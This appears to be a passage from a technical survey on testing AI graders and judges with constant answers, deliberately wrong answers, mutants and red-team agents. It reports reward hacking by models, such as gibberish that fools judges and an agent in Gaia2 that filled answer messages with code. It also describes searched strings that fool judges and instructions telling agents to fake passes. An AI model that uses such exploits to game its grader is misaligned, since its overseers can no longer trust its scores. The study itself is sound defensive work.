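The researchers had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training to get these results. Without that, only 19 of 174,760 replies from their small starting model fitted any pattern, and no run led to exploitation within 300 steps. But models sometimes find such replies unaided, as in the failed run that Zhao and colleagues investigated. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also reports a model that discovered empty symbols and gibberish during training. Sampling the starting model is therefore worthwhile, in addition to probing the judge.

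A simple rule could block many of these replies before they reach the judge. Lyu and colleagues' maths problems require a final answer in a marked box, and none of their 14 replies has one, so a grader that failed every reply without a box would fail them all. It would also reject some correct answers. In a hand check of 200 replies, a rule-based checker that requires the box rejected five correct answers. A model could also learn to put "{" in the box, so the tester would need to rerun the probe with boxed versions of the replies.

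### Constants optimised against the judge

Unlike a plain constant, the widely reported null model by Zheng and colleagues imitates the layout of the judge's own prompt, so that the judge misidentifies the texts it is comparing. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 76.8%. The researchers then used the judge's responses to search for a better opening, which raised the rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. They ran the search on public instructions from outside the benchmark, so the text worked on questions it had not been fitted to.

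Like "Pick me!", this constant contains no answer, but it tests something different. A tester can write a trivial constant without knowing anything about the grader, and if it passes, an ordinary model could plausibly produce it by accident. Creating an optimised constant requires knowing the judge's prompt or querying the judge many times. It shows what a deliberate attacker could achieve, and perhaps what long training could find. AlpacaEval's judge did well on the trivial test and very badly on the optimised one, so a low success rate for trivial constants doesn't rule out a high one for constants found by search.

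Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested Zhao and colleagues' ten replies and a pool of searched strings on the same judges. On MATH, the ten replies fooled Omni-Judge, a specialised judge, on 0.01% of problems, and the searched strings fooled it on 99.41%. Part of the gap comes from the number of tries, because the study counts the judge as fooled on a problem if any string in the pool works, and a pool can hold hundreds of strings. The set-up also matters, since Zhao and colleagues had measured an average of 23.4% with the same replies, judge and dataset. A fixed list of trivial constants allows comparisons between judges if the prompt and the counting rule stay the same. A searched result also depends on the effort put into the search, so a tester who reports one should give the number of strings and queries it took.

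## Deliberately wrong answers, collected or written for the purpose

A grader can reject every empty and constant submission and still pass an answer that gets the task slightly wrong. Testing for this requires wrong answers that look like real work, which are harder to label than blank ones. Testers write wrong answers from a list of known grader bugs, collect them from real attempts, or write them after reading the grader's code. Each method needs its own check that the answers are wrong.

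### Working from a list of known bugs

Programmers who write graders tend to make the same few mistakes. A tester can list the mistakes and generate wrong answers that would get past each one. Ray does this for graders of maths answers, code and tool calls written in JSON, a text format for structured data. The method is a form of fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find faults. The list includes these mistakes:

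| Grader | Mistake | Wrong submission that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Takes the first number anywhere in the reply | Mentions the right number, then concludes with another |
| Maths | Ignores contradictions | Gives two different final answers |
| Maths | Allows too much tolerance | Gives a nearby wrong value |
| Tool calls | Checks only that the required fields exist | Calls the wrong tool, or passes wrong values |
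| Tool calls | Keeps one of two duplicate fields | Gives two values for the same field |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests | Handles only the cases in those tests |
| Code | Accepts printed text as a result | Prints the expected text without computing it |

Labeling answers written from a template takes almost no work, because the template determines whether they are correct. For example, a template that mentions the right number and then concludes with a different one always produces a wrong answer.

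Ray wrote a deliberately buggy grader and a strict one for each format, and ran both on the same answers. Over ten runs, the buggy graders passed 83.2% of the wrong maths answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs. The strict graders passed none. Only the maths set also contained right answers, so the false reject rate can't be measured on the other two.

These rates are weak evidence of how graders perform in actual use, because the bugs and the wrong answers come from the same list. For example, in Ray's step-by-step repair of the tool-call grader, the buggy version passed 437 of 500 wrong calls. As Ray added checks for the tool name, the values, extra fields, duplicate fields and the exact format, the number fell to 374, 187, 124, 62 and 0. The list has eight kinds of wrong call, and every drop is close to a multiple of one eighth of 500, so the false accept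 rate is roughly the share of kinds that the grader still misses. Adding four more kinds that the buggy grader catches would have lowered its rate from 87% to about 58% with no change to the grader.

The same caution applies to how quickly a search can find a wrong answer that passes. Ray ran a search that picked answers from a fixed pool using only the grader's verdicts. It succeeded within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in all of them. But if 87% of a pool passes, as in the tool-call test set, two random picks will include a passing answer about 98% of the time, so the search may have been no better than random picking.

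The probes are more informative when somebody else wrote the grader. Ray ran 60 wrong maths answers through math-verify, an open-source checker, and it passed 10. All ten state the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Ray's rules require the mark but math-verify's don't, so these answers would arguably be right on a benchmark that doesn't require it. A tester with different rules would have to relabel the probes. Another open-source tool, jsonschema, passed none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any, and Ray rightly doesn't count that as a success.

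### Lessons from programming courses

Real submissions contain mistakes that nobody anticipated. Submissions that a grader has already rejected can't reveal its false accepts, though a tester can use them to test a replacement grader. To find false accepts, the tester needs submissions that the grader accepted and evidence other than its verdict that they are wrong.

Programming teachers ran into this problem long before anyone graded AI agents. In many courses, students write tests as well as programs, and teachers grade the tests by running them on a collection of correct and faulty programs. Good tests pass the correct programs and fail the faulty ones. If the programs come from other students, someone first has to decide which are faulty.

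*Who Tests the Testers?* (Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler, 2018) compared ways of deciding which student programs are faulty. On one assignment with 38 student programs, the instructors' tests marked 28% as faulty. Adding the tests of every student whose suite accepted the instructors' own solution raised the figure to 89%. Many of the added tests required behaviour that the assignment didn't specify. For example, an assignment might ask for a sorted tree of numbers without saying where duplicates go. A student who puts them on the left may write a test that requires this. If the instructors' solution also puts them on the left, it passes the test, and every correct program that puts them on the right counts as faulty.

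To fix this, the researchers wrote seven correct solutions that differ where the assignment leaves a choice, and trusted a student's tests only if all seven passed them. This brought the figure down to 57%, still twice the instructors' original figure. Students had found real bugs that the instructors' tests missed, although the instructors had refined those tests over several years. When a student's test and the instructors' tests disagree, Wrenn and colleagues recommend reading the assignment and then either adding the test to the official ones or ruling it out by writing another correct solution that fails it.

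New wrong answers can also be based on real mistakes. *Conceptual Mutation Testing for Student Programming Misconceptions* (2024) built faulty programs from misconceptions in earlier students' work on three assignments. These did better than the faulty programs written by the course staff.

### Wrong programs that passed AtCoder's tests

AtCoder, a programming contest site, accepts a program if it gives the expected output on a set of hidden tests. Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 AtCoder problems and found wrong ones for 43.4% of the problems. Most of the same team described the labelling in *TrickyBugs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 3,043 such programs. They generated 100 random valid inputs for each problem, ran the accepted programs on them, and took the most common output for each input as correct. The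 team checked a case by hand if 95% or fewer of the programs agreed on an output.

A majority vote of this kind gives a wrong label if most of the programs share a mistake, and a meaningless one if the input breaks the problem's rules, because then no output is right. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, added safeguards against both. They took up to 200 accepted C++ programs for each of 106 AtCoder problems, 20,375 in total. For each problem, a coding agent wrote up to 50 test inputs after seeing only the problem statement and one accepted solution. Eight accepted solutions supplied the expected output for each input. A separate program, written by a model from the problem statement alone, checked that the input was legal. Where the expected output was in dispute, the researchers used slow programs that try every possibility.

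With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, the number of suspect programs fell as follows:

| Stage | Programs left |
|---|---|
| Agent's tests fail the program and the official tests do not find a logic error | 746 |
| After removing programs that the official tests catch as too slow | 736 |
| After removing failures that did not repeat reliably | 729 |
| After removing cases where the expected output was wrong | 604 |
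| After removing mere rounding differences | 589 |

One of the 589 programs is meant to find the length of the longest repeated stretch in a string. For "aa" it returns 0 instead of 1, because it doesn't count a single-letter repeat at the start.

The fourth stage, which matters most for the labels, removed 125 programs, 123 of them solutions to a single problem. For that problem, the output that the researchers had taken from their eight solutions differed from the one chosen by a vote among 200 accepted programs. Without this check, 17% of the 729 labels would have been wrong, nearly all because of this one mistake.

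Adding more solutions to a vote doesn't always make the result more reliable. On problems from Codeforces, another contest site, the researchers compared three human solutions with a panel of solutions written by language models. The panel outvoted the human solutions on 15 inputs, and the human solutions were right on all 15. On one AtCoder problem, a checking program written independently for the audit was based on the same misreading of the problem statement as the faulty programs. In both cases the extra solutions shared a mistake, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

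Five agents together exposed 906 wrong programs, including the 589. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 203 of these and overturned none. The legality check excluded another 1,094 programs because every input that made them fail was illegal. Some of those programs may well be wrong, but nobody has shown it.

The 589 programs are 2.9% of the accepted programs in the audit. This is a lower bound on the share of accepted programs that should have been rejected, not on the false accept rate. Xie and colleagues sampled rejected programs separately and used them to test the agents' inputs. The five agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of 26,682 known wrong programs, compared with 93.6% for AtCoder's own tests.

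### Signs that are not proof

The AtCoder method needs many accepted solutions to each problem and a single correct output for each input. Most agent tasks have neither, so testers rely on weaker evidence that a passing submission is wrong.

One such sign is failing a stricter set of tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026), who is not part of the Veritas team, trained a small model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Gupta and Joshi cite the 8.37-point rise in reward from this experiment. During training, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed those in MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 generated tests per problem. An audit under written rules, with people settling the hard cases, confirmed only 47.57% of these programs as wrong. Users have also reported wrong tests and wrong reference solutions in MBPP+.

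Another sign of a wrong fix, though not proof, is that the patch behaves differently from the reference solution. Of the 873 training patches that Rajan examined, 169 gave a different result from the reference on an input that the bug report describes. The model reviewer classified 60 of the 169 as wrong, 91 as harmless and 18 as unclear. The harmless differences included formatting and the order of items. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. One of the 60 wrong fixes removed the HTTPS and signature checks from an endpoint that issues login tokens.

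| Sign that a passing submission is wrong | Cases | Confirmed wrong | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on a described input | 169 | 36% | Rajan |
| Fails a stricter set of tests | 2,821 | 48% | *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* |
| Reliably disagrees with eight accepted solutions | 729 | 81% | Xie and colleagues |

The studies used different tasks and different methods of confirmation, so their percentages can't be used to rank the three signs. But the percentages show that none of the signs is good enough to use as a label by itself.

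Answers written to be wrong also need checking, because Rajan's attacking model often returned the correct fix. Showing the model the first 30 lines of the reference as the fix to avoid cut the share of passing patches that matched the reference from 31% to 4%. This precaution is easy, but it left six correct fixes among 141 supposed exploits.

### Reading the grader to find its gaps

A tester who can read the grader can write wrong answers that target what it fails to check. In their audit of Agents' Last Exam, Zhang and colleagues had a model read each grader and list its decision boundaries, the points where a change in the submission should change the verdict. For each boundary, the model wrote a wrong answer just outside it and a right answer just inside it, both as files the grader can read.

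The first model flagged 723 suspected defects, of which 715 pointed to code that exists. The second model tried to refute each one, given only the suspected defect and the code, and rejected any that were doubtful. In 83% of its 565 rejections, the reason was that the behaviour was intended or the harm was exaggerated. Only 4% involved misread code or invented numbers. So the first model usually read the code correctly, and the two models mostly disagreed about what the task requires. Running a submission can't settle what the task requires, because it shows only what score the grader gives.

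The researchers confirmed 36 of the surviving suspicions by running submissions. One of the surviving suspicions concerns a task in which the agent loads sales transactions into a database and matches each to a customer. The grader compares five totals and never checks the matching, so it gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". An agent could easily produce this result by accident, for example if its customer lookup failed on every row.

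Another task asks for a survival analysis, a statistical study of the time until an event such as death or failure. The grader searches the agent's script for five text patterns, and a line of code that never runs can match all of them. The grader passed a submission in which random numbers had replaced the survival times. An honest agent is unlikely to submit that, but the grader would also miss ordinary errors in the calculation for the same reason.

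Of the 158 suspected faults that survived, 91 would make a grader too lenient and 29 too strict. The rest are missing checks, crashes and inconsistent behaviour.

To check that the reading model didn't find fault with every grader, the researchers gave it one they had written to be correct and one with a planted defect. It reported nothing on the correct grader and found the planted defect. This is a sensible control, though one grader of each kind is a very small test.

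A model judge's instructions sometimes show the boundary between passing and failing answers. The MCP-Atlas judge is supposed to accept numbers that are up to five percent off. To test this, Zhang and colleagues wrote answers with numbers six percent off, and the judge wrongly passed them on 40 of 500 tasks. It also wrongly failed answers that were four percent off on 100 tasks, so it does not apply the rule reliably in either direction.

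### Cost, realism and labels compared

| Source of wrong answers | Cost | Realism | Reliability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known bugs | Very low, and one template serves many tasks | Low, because it covers only listed mistakes | High, if the tester's rules match the task's |
| Real attempts | Low to collect from logs, higher to label | High | Low until independent evidence confirms it |
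| Grader's code | Moderate, with new answers for every task | Mixed | High if the answer breaks a stated requirement |

Ray's experiments ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. For the AtCoder audit, the agents whose times Xie and colleagues could measure took a median of 6 to 23 minutes per problem to write the test inputs, not counting the labelling. Rajan's comparison of training patches with their references cost $45.88 in model calls, or about five cents per patch, not counting the review of the differences. Answers written from a grader's code can also be wasted if the reference solution fails in the tester's setup. This happened with nearly half of the suspicions that Zhang and colleagues tried to test.

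The sources also suit different purposes. A list of known bugs is best for quickly checking that a grader avoids common mistakes, and for repeating that check after every change to the grader's code. Reading the code is better for finding defects specific to one task. Measuring how often the grader errs on ordinary work requires a sample of real attempts from agents like those it will judge. Contest programs written by people may contain different mistakes from a language model's.

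For reinforcement learning, a tester can collect wrong answers by sampling from the model before training begins. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem before training, and the audit counted how many passed the MBPP tests but failed MBPP+. Problems with more of these solutions also tended to have more programs of the same kind rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Both counts treat failure on MBPP+ as the sign of a wrong program, so the correlation doesn't show that the programs were wrong, but a tester can use the audit to decide which problems to label carefully first. Zhang trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, for only 400 steps, so a larger model might learn mistakes that its early samples don't contain.

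## Altering a correct solution to see whether the grader notices

Mutation testing checks a grader with altered copies of the reference solution, called mutants. Each mutant changes one thing, such as a comparison, a number or a step. If the grader passes a mutant, either the grader missed a fault or the change was harmless, and the tester has to find out which.

### Killed, surviving and equivalent mutants

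Programmers developed this method in the 1970s to judge their own tests. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) stated its main assumption, that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. If it holds, a tester can work with simple errors, which a program can generate by the thousand. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues added the assumption that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to correct.

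A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of small change. For example, an operator might turn "less than" into "at most", swap "and" for "or", or delete a statement. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Otherwise the mutant survives. An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it, and the mutation score leaves it out:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

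The function clamp(x, lo, hi) forces a number into a range. It returns lo if x is less than lo, hi if x is greater than hi, and x otherwise. Suppose the grader tests it only on the range 0 to 10, with the inputs 5 and −1, and expects 5 and 0. The table shows what three mutants return for those inputs and for a possible third input, 11.

| Version | At 5 | At −1 | At 11 | Two tests | With a test at 11 |
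|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 10 | passes | passes |
| Upper bound deleted | 5 | 0 | 11 | survives | killed |
| Returns hi where it should return lo | 5 | 10 | 10 | killed | killed |
| "Less than lo" becomes "at most lo" | 5 | 0 | 10 | equivalent | equivalent |

The last mutant takes a different path only when x equals lo, so its output never changes. That leaves two mutants to count. The original two tests kill one of them, for a score of 50%. Adding the test at 11 kills the other and raises the score to 100%.

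A tester who didn't recognise the equivalent mutant would calculate 1/3 and then 2/3, and would keep looking for a test to kill the last mutant when none exists. Software can identify many equivalent mutants but not all, because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way.

Even a score of 100% shows only that the grader catches the mutants the tester made. For example, a submission that ignores lo and hi and always uses 0 and 10 passes all three tests. To catch it, the grader would need a test on another range, and none of these mutants would lead the tester to add one.

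### How well mutants stand in for real faults

In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (2014), René Just and colleagues tested the coupling effect on 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs, using about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they counted the mutants that the developers' tests killed with and without the test that exposes the fault. For 73% of the faults, adding that test killed more mutants. A programmer trying to kill the surviving mutants might therefore have written a test that caught the fault.

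Just and colleagues found that test suites that killed more mutants also caught more real faults. The link held after they allowed for how much of the code each suite ran, which could otherwise have explained it.

The other 27% of faults had no such link to the mutants. For some, a better operator would help, such as one that swaps two arguments or changes a type conversion. Others, such as a wrong choice of algorithm, are too large for any small change to imitate.

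*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) later used a stricter measure, comparing 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests fail on each and why they fail. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and 51.03% of the faults had at least one such mutant. The two studies used different faults and definitions, so the 73% and the 51% don't contradict each other. But about a quarter of the real faults in the earlier study, and nearly half in this one, had no mutant that resembled them. A surviving mutant is therefore better evidence about a grader than a high mutation score.

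Both studies are about faults in ordinary software projects. An agent's honest attempt at a task may well be close to correct, as Budd and colleagues assumed, but an agent that gives up halfway or has learned to produce what the grader rewards can submit something far from correct.

### Action sequences with a step missing

The method also works on solutions that are not programs. In τ²-bench, the reference solution is a list of actions, such as looking up a customer and changing a booking. Zhang and colleagues altered these lists automatically for all 146 airline and banking tasks in their audit. To make a near-miss, they removed one action or changed one argument to a neighbouring value. They also made correct variants by adding something harmless, such as an extra lookup. They ran every altered list in a fresh copy of the environment.

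The grader gave the right verdict on every probe for 89 of the 146 tasks. On another 24, all airline tasks, a no-op passes the database comparison. On the remaining 33, the grader rejected the no-op but accepted at least one near-miss, and it rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses per task. It accepted every correct variant on all 146 tasks.

The 53% covers only the 33 tasks on which the grader had already missed something. Including the 89 tasks on which it caught everything, the average for all 122 tasks is about 87%. The overall figure is more useful for judging the benchmark, but on one of the 33 weak tasks, an agent that skips one required step or gets one argument slightly wrong has nearly an even chance of passing.

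In the banking task where an identity check leaves a record, the grader catches a near-miss. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and removed only the call that logs the check, along with its result. The customer still gives her date of birth and address in the conversation, and her application for a new card is still in the database, but the grader fails the run. If the check had left no record, comparing databases could not have revealed that it was missing.

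### Patches with a piece missing

For SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues deleted one added line from each task's reference patch. They could build such a mutant for 131 of their 140 tasks, and the grader rejected it on every task with stable verdicts. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting a line from a fix often breaks the program or undoes the fix, which almost any test would detect.

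Zhang and colleagues also tested DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Its tests were written by hand to accept any implementation with the requested features, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest graders in their audit. They excluded 7 of the 113 tasks because the reference solution failed or gave unstable verdicts. For each of the other 106, they removed one hunk (a continuous block of changes) from the reference patch at a time. On 36 tasks (34%), at least one of the incomplete patches still got full marks.

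Zhang and colleagues describe these patches as incomplete by construction. They are incomplete compared with the reference patch, but a reference patch can contain changes that the task did not require. When Zhang and colleagues removed single lines instead of hunks, patches got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was a comment or documentation, so they left out the single-line figure. Removing a whole hunk is less likely to be harmless, but on some of the 36 tasks the grader may still have been right to pass the shortened patch.

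The 34% also isn't comparable with the clean result on SWE-bench Verified, because each SWE-bench task had one mutant, while a DeepSWE task had one for every hunk in its patch. Patches with more hunks therefore gave the grader more chances to make a mistake.

### Corrupted files and the need for adjudication

In Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science, the reference solution is a script, and the tests examine the files it leaves behind. Zhang and colleagues made two mutants of each script, one that stops after the first three quarters and one without its last line that has an effect. They also ran the full script and then damaged one of its output files, with up to three such mutants per task. They used these operators on the files:

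- multiply a number by 1.1, or by 10 on TB-Science only;
- remove a field or a record;
- cut the file to 90% of its length;
- change a comparison or a true value in source code;
- empty the file.

They chose the operators by file type, without reading the tests. This makes the method quick to apply to a new task, but nobody knows in advance whether a change will make the solution wrong. Changing a measured value by 10% might make the solution wrong in one task but be within the permitted error in another.

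The official tests passed 90 of the 279 mutants. Zhang and colleagues inspected those 90 and reached a very different result from the 32% false accept rate calculated from the raw count.

| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | TB-Science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 133 | 146 | 279 |
| Rejected by the official tests | 89 | 100 | 189 |
| Passed, with the same effect as the reference | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| Passed, different but still correct | 19 | 23 | 42 |
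| Passed, although it breaks a requirement | 10 | 5 | 15 |

This inspection, called adjudication, starts by checking whether the mutant has a different effect from the reference. In 33 cases it didn't, because the cut had removed only a printed message, a check or something else that leaves the result unchanged. For the other 57, a person had to compare the mutant with the task's requirements. If the mutant breaks a requirement, the grader has a defect. Otherwise the probe was mislabeled, and the tester changes its label from "wrong" to "right".

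The damaged-plate task in TB-Science has examples of both kinds of harmless mutant. Cutting the reference script removed only settings that matched the defaults, so the shortened scripts built the same program. Another mutant changed a test for a slope of "at most zero" to "below zero". As in the clamp example, the two versions differ only when a value is exactly on the boundary. The mutated program still located the damage accurately enough in all seven hidden inspections, and Zhang and colleagues counted it as correct.

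The second example shows why graders of agents' work need a broader definition of "equivalent" than the traditional one. A mutant may behave differently from the reference on some input and still do everything the task requires. Treating every surviving mutant as wrong would lead the designer to write tests that reject correct work.

After adjudication, the estimated false accept rate is 15 out of 204, or about 7%. The 204 wrong mutants are the 15 that revealed defects plus the 189 that the grader rejected. Only one in six surviving mutants revealed a defect, so survival alone does not reliably indicate one.

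One weakness of the estimate is that Zhang and colleagues adjudicated only the mutants that passed, because those verdicts were surprising. They accepted the other 189 as wrong because the official tests had rejected them, so they would have missed any harmless change that overly strict tests rejected. This could well have happened a few times, since most of the mutants that passed were harmless. A tester who also wants to find false rejects should adjudicate a random sample of the rejected mutants.

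Dropping the surprising cases would be quicker but would hide the defects the tester is looking for. Zhang and colleagues also deleted checks from the τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified graders to see whether their probes would detect the deletions.

### Wrong patches written by a model

A fixed operator changes one spot in the code regardless of the task, while a language model can read the bug report and write a wrong patch that looks like a programmer's mistake. Two studies from 2026 use such patches to improve the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

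Their forerunner is UTBoost, a 2025 system that has a model write extra tests from the bug report and the surrounding code. It finds weak tests using patches that agents have submitted, so it depends on the mistakes those agents made. Zhang and colleagues cite it for finding 26 tasks whose tests accepted wrong patches.

#### SWE-ABS

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, work in two stages, with GPT-5 as the model. Boxi Yu also led the work on UTBoost.

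In the first stage, the model reads the bug report, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any test that depends on details of the reference patch. For example, one early test required an exact error message, and the revised version checks only for a few important words and the column names. Next, a program finds the nearby lines of code that affect the patch or depend on it, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that the existing tests don't run.

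In the second stage, the model writes up to two mutants per task, which are patches that pass the original tests but are meant to be wrong. A majority vote across three separate model judgements determines whether each patch is relevant to the bug and whether it is actually wrong. If a wrong patch passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If an equivalent patch fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

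One mutant concerns astropy, an astronomy library that reads a file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The fix should recognise the marker in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passes because the original tests cover only the first two.

The model sometimes failed to write a wrong patch. In one case it explained in detail how it had broken the drawing of grid lines in matplotlib, a plotting library, but its code was the same as the reference except for a missing comment. An explanation from the model that wrote a mutant is therefore not enough to label it. The voting was much more reliable, agreeing with a human on 98 of 100 sampled mutants.

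Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.78%), including at least one on 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average, and the leading agent's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same patches, affecting 10 tasks.

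Mutants account for only part of this effect. The first batch of extra tests, requested from a strong model, lowered the average score by 10.34 points, which was most of the total drop. Aiming tests at unused lines increased the drop to 11.30 points. Adding the mutants increased it to 14.56 and raised the number of affected tasks from 198 to 251.

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that, on 53 tasks, some tests would reject correct fixes that differed from the reference. The automatic loosening had missed all of these. The published results use corrected tests for the 53 tasks. Excluding those tasks, the average fall is 11.22 points, so a cautious estimate would be between 11 and 15.

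They repeated the experiment on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, choosing only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and the average score fell by 16.46 points. Agents fail more of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but its tests are no better at rejecting wrong patches.

#### Probe to Generate

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the traditional operators and add mutants written by GPT-5-mini. For each task, they try each of 32 operators ten times where the code allows it, and ask the model for ten wrong patches. They also give the model the original tests, so it can target what those tests don't check. Automatic filters then remove duplicates, changes of wording and mutants that a model classifies as equivalent.

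| Source of mutants | Surviving mutants | Tasks with a survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed operators | 209 | 50 of 500 |
| Language model | 1,915 | 380 of 500 |
| Both | 2,124 | 385 of 500 |

The two sources found surviving mutants on 77% of tasks. This helps to explain why the tests caught every patch when Zhang and colleagues deleted one line from each, since tests that catch a crude deletion can still miss a mutant written to get past them.

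But the 77% probably overstates how many tasks have weak tests. Li and colleagues automatically screened out mutants equivalent to the reference solution, but they acknowledge that some may remain. The tests they built next provide better evidence. A model compared each surviving mutant with the reference and wrote tests to distinguish them. The researchers kept a test only if the reference passed it and at least one survivor failed it.

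A test could meet both conditions and still depend on how the reference is written. To find such tests, Li and colleagues rewrote the reference without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. They discarded any test that failed on a rewritten version, and had a model look for other tests tied to the reference. These two steps removed 23% of the tests. The remaining 1,014 tests cover 211 tasks, or 42% of the benchmark.

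The rewritten versions are correct, but they all behave exactly like the reference, so they can't expose a test that requires behaviour the task doesn't specify. If the reference prints a certain error message, every rewritten version prints it too, so only the model's review can catch a test that requires that message.

One of the resulting tests concerns Django, a web framework. The reference patch changes how the function `escape` writes certain characters and updates a second function, `urlize`, which has to read that output when it turns web addresses into links. An agent called Trae changed only `escape`, and its patch passed because the original tests never call `urlize`. Li and colleagues had a mutant with a fault in `urlize`, and the mutant passed for the same reason. The test they wrote to catch it also caught the agent's patch.

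The researchers ran the new tests on patches from ten leading agents. The tests rejected 329 patches that had passed before, and scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points, 6.6 on average. Repeating the whole process twice gave average falls of 7.06 and 6.24 points. The researchers also inspected 66 of the rejected patches and judged them all wrong, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere.

For comparison, they reran UTBoost with the same model. It rejected 129 patches and lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points. Only 14 patches failed under both methods, so each method missed most of what the other rejected.

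#### Why the two studies disagree

Seven agents appear in both studies with the same original score. Their new scores differ widely.

| Agent | Original tests | Yu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| EPAM AI | 76.8% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 68.8% |
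| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| TRAE | 75.2% | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 60.4% | 67.8% |

The tests by Yu and colleagues give scores 5.6 to 10.2 points lower. Either they catch wrong patches that the other tests miss, or they reject some correct ones, or both. The two studies agree much better on ranking, with six of the seven agents in the same order and only TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code placed differently.

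Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as wrong. Both studies treat the reference patch as the standard, but a reference can do more than the task asks. In a Django example from Yu and colleagues, the patch should pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the reference converts the password to text first. The original tests use only a text password. A new test uses a number, and 25 patches that had passed fail because they leave out the conversion.

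Yu and colleagues call these patches wrong, and a careful programmer might well have added the conversion. But the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. If Django never has to accept one, the new test has the same flaw OpenAI found in the pylint task, where the tests required something the description left out. As in any other adjudication, someone has to decide what the task requires, because the reference solution's behaviour can't settle it.

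This matters more when publishing new scores than when looking for gaps. A new test that rejects a correct patch lowers an agent's score, while a surviving mutant still shows the tester where to look, even if it later proves harmless.

### Perturbed actions in Gaia2, and what training found

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used mutants to test a grader that is partly a model. Their benchmark gives agents tasks on a simulated phone with apps for email, messages, calendars and shopping. An agent can look things up any number of times. The grader checks only actions that change something or send a message, comparing them with the reference actions. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a model judges whether free text, such as the email's body, is equivalent.

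To test this grader, Froger and colleagues altered the reference actions in ways they knew would either keep the solution correct or make it wrong. They then checked that the grader's verdicts changed only when they should. They note that this method catches only the behaviour the tester thought of, and that the altered sequences may not look like anything a real agent would do.

They therefore added a second test, with 450 real runs that people had labelled. The grader agreed with the labels on 98% of the runs. It was right about 99% of the runs it passed, and it passed 95% of the runs that should have passed. A simpler grader, in which one model received all the actions and criteria at once, agreed with the labels on only 72% of the runs and was right about just 53% of those it passed.

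Froger and colleagues also used the grader as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent exploited the first version on search tasks. In these tasks, the grader checks only one action, the message that gives the user the answer. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code, which contained no useful answer but led the judge to pass it.

A small change to a correct answer would not lead a tester to this exploit. If the right answer is the name of a city, the obvious mutants are another city, a misspelt name or an empty message. The agent's message was far from any correct answer, so it didn't fit the assumption that authors are nearly right. The paper doesn't report whether the altered actions were already in use when the agent found the exploit, so this may not be a case where they failed to detect it.

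The team fixed the grader by having the judge also check the style of each message, in the same way for every task. This stopped the exploit in later training runs, and they saw no further cheating.

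## Agents told to pass without doing the task

The Gaia2 agent found its exploit during training. A red-team agent, which is told to get a pass without doing the task, can look for such exploits earlier. The tester doesn't have to think of the exploit first, as they would when writing a constant answer or a mutant. But the agent may solve the task anyway, so someone has to check how it got each pass.

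### The parts of a red-team audit

The tester adds an instruction to the ordinary task description, telling the agent to pass without doing the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told their agent to find the easiest way to fake a passing result and said that a legitimate solution would not count. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also told their agent to stop and report if it found no way around the grader. Without that instruction, a capable agent that can't find a way to cheat may do the task instead, and the tester then learns nothing about the grader from its pass.

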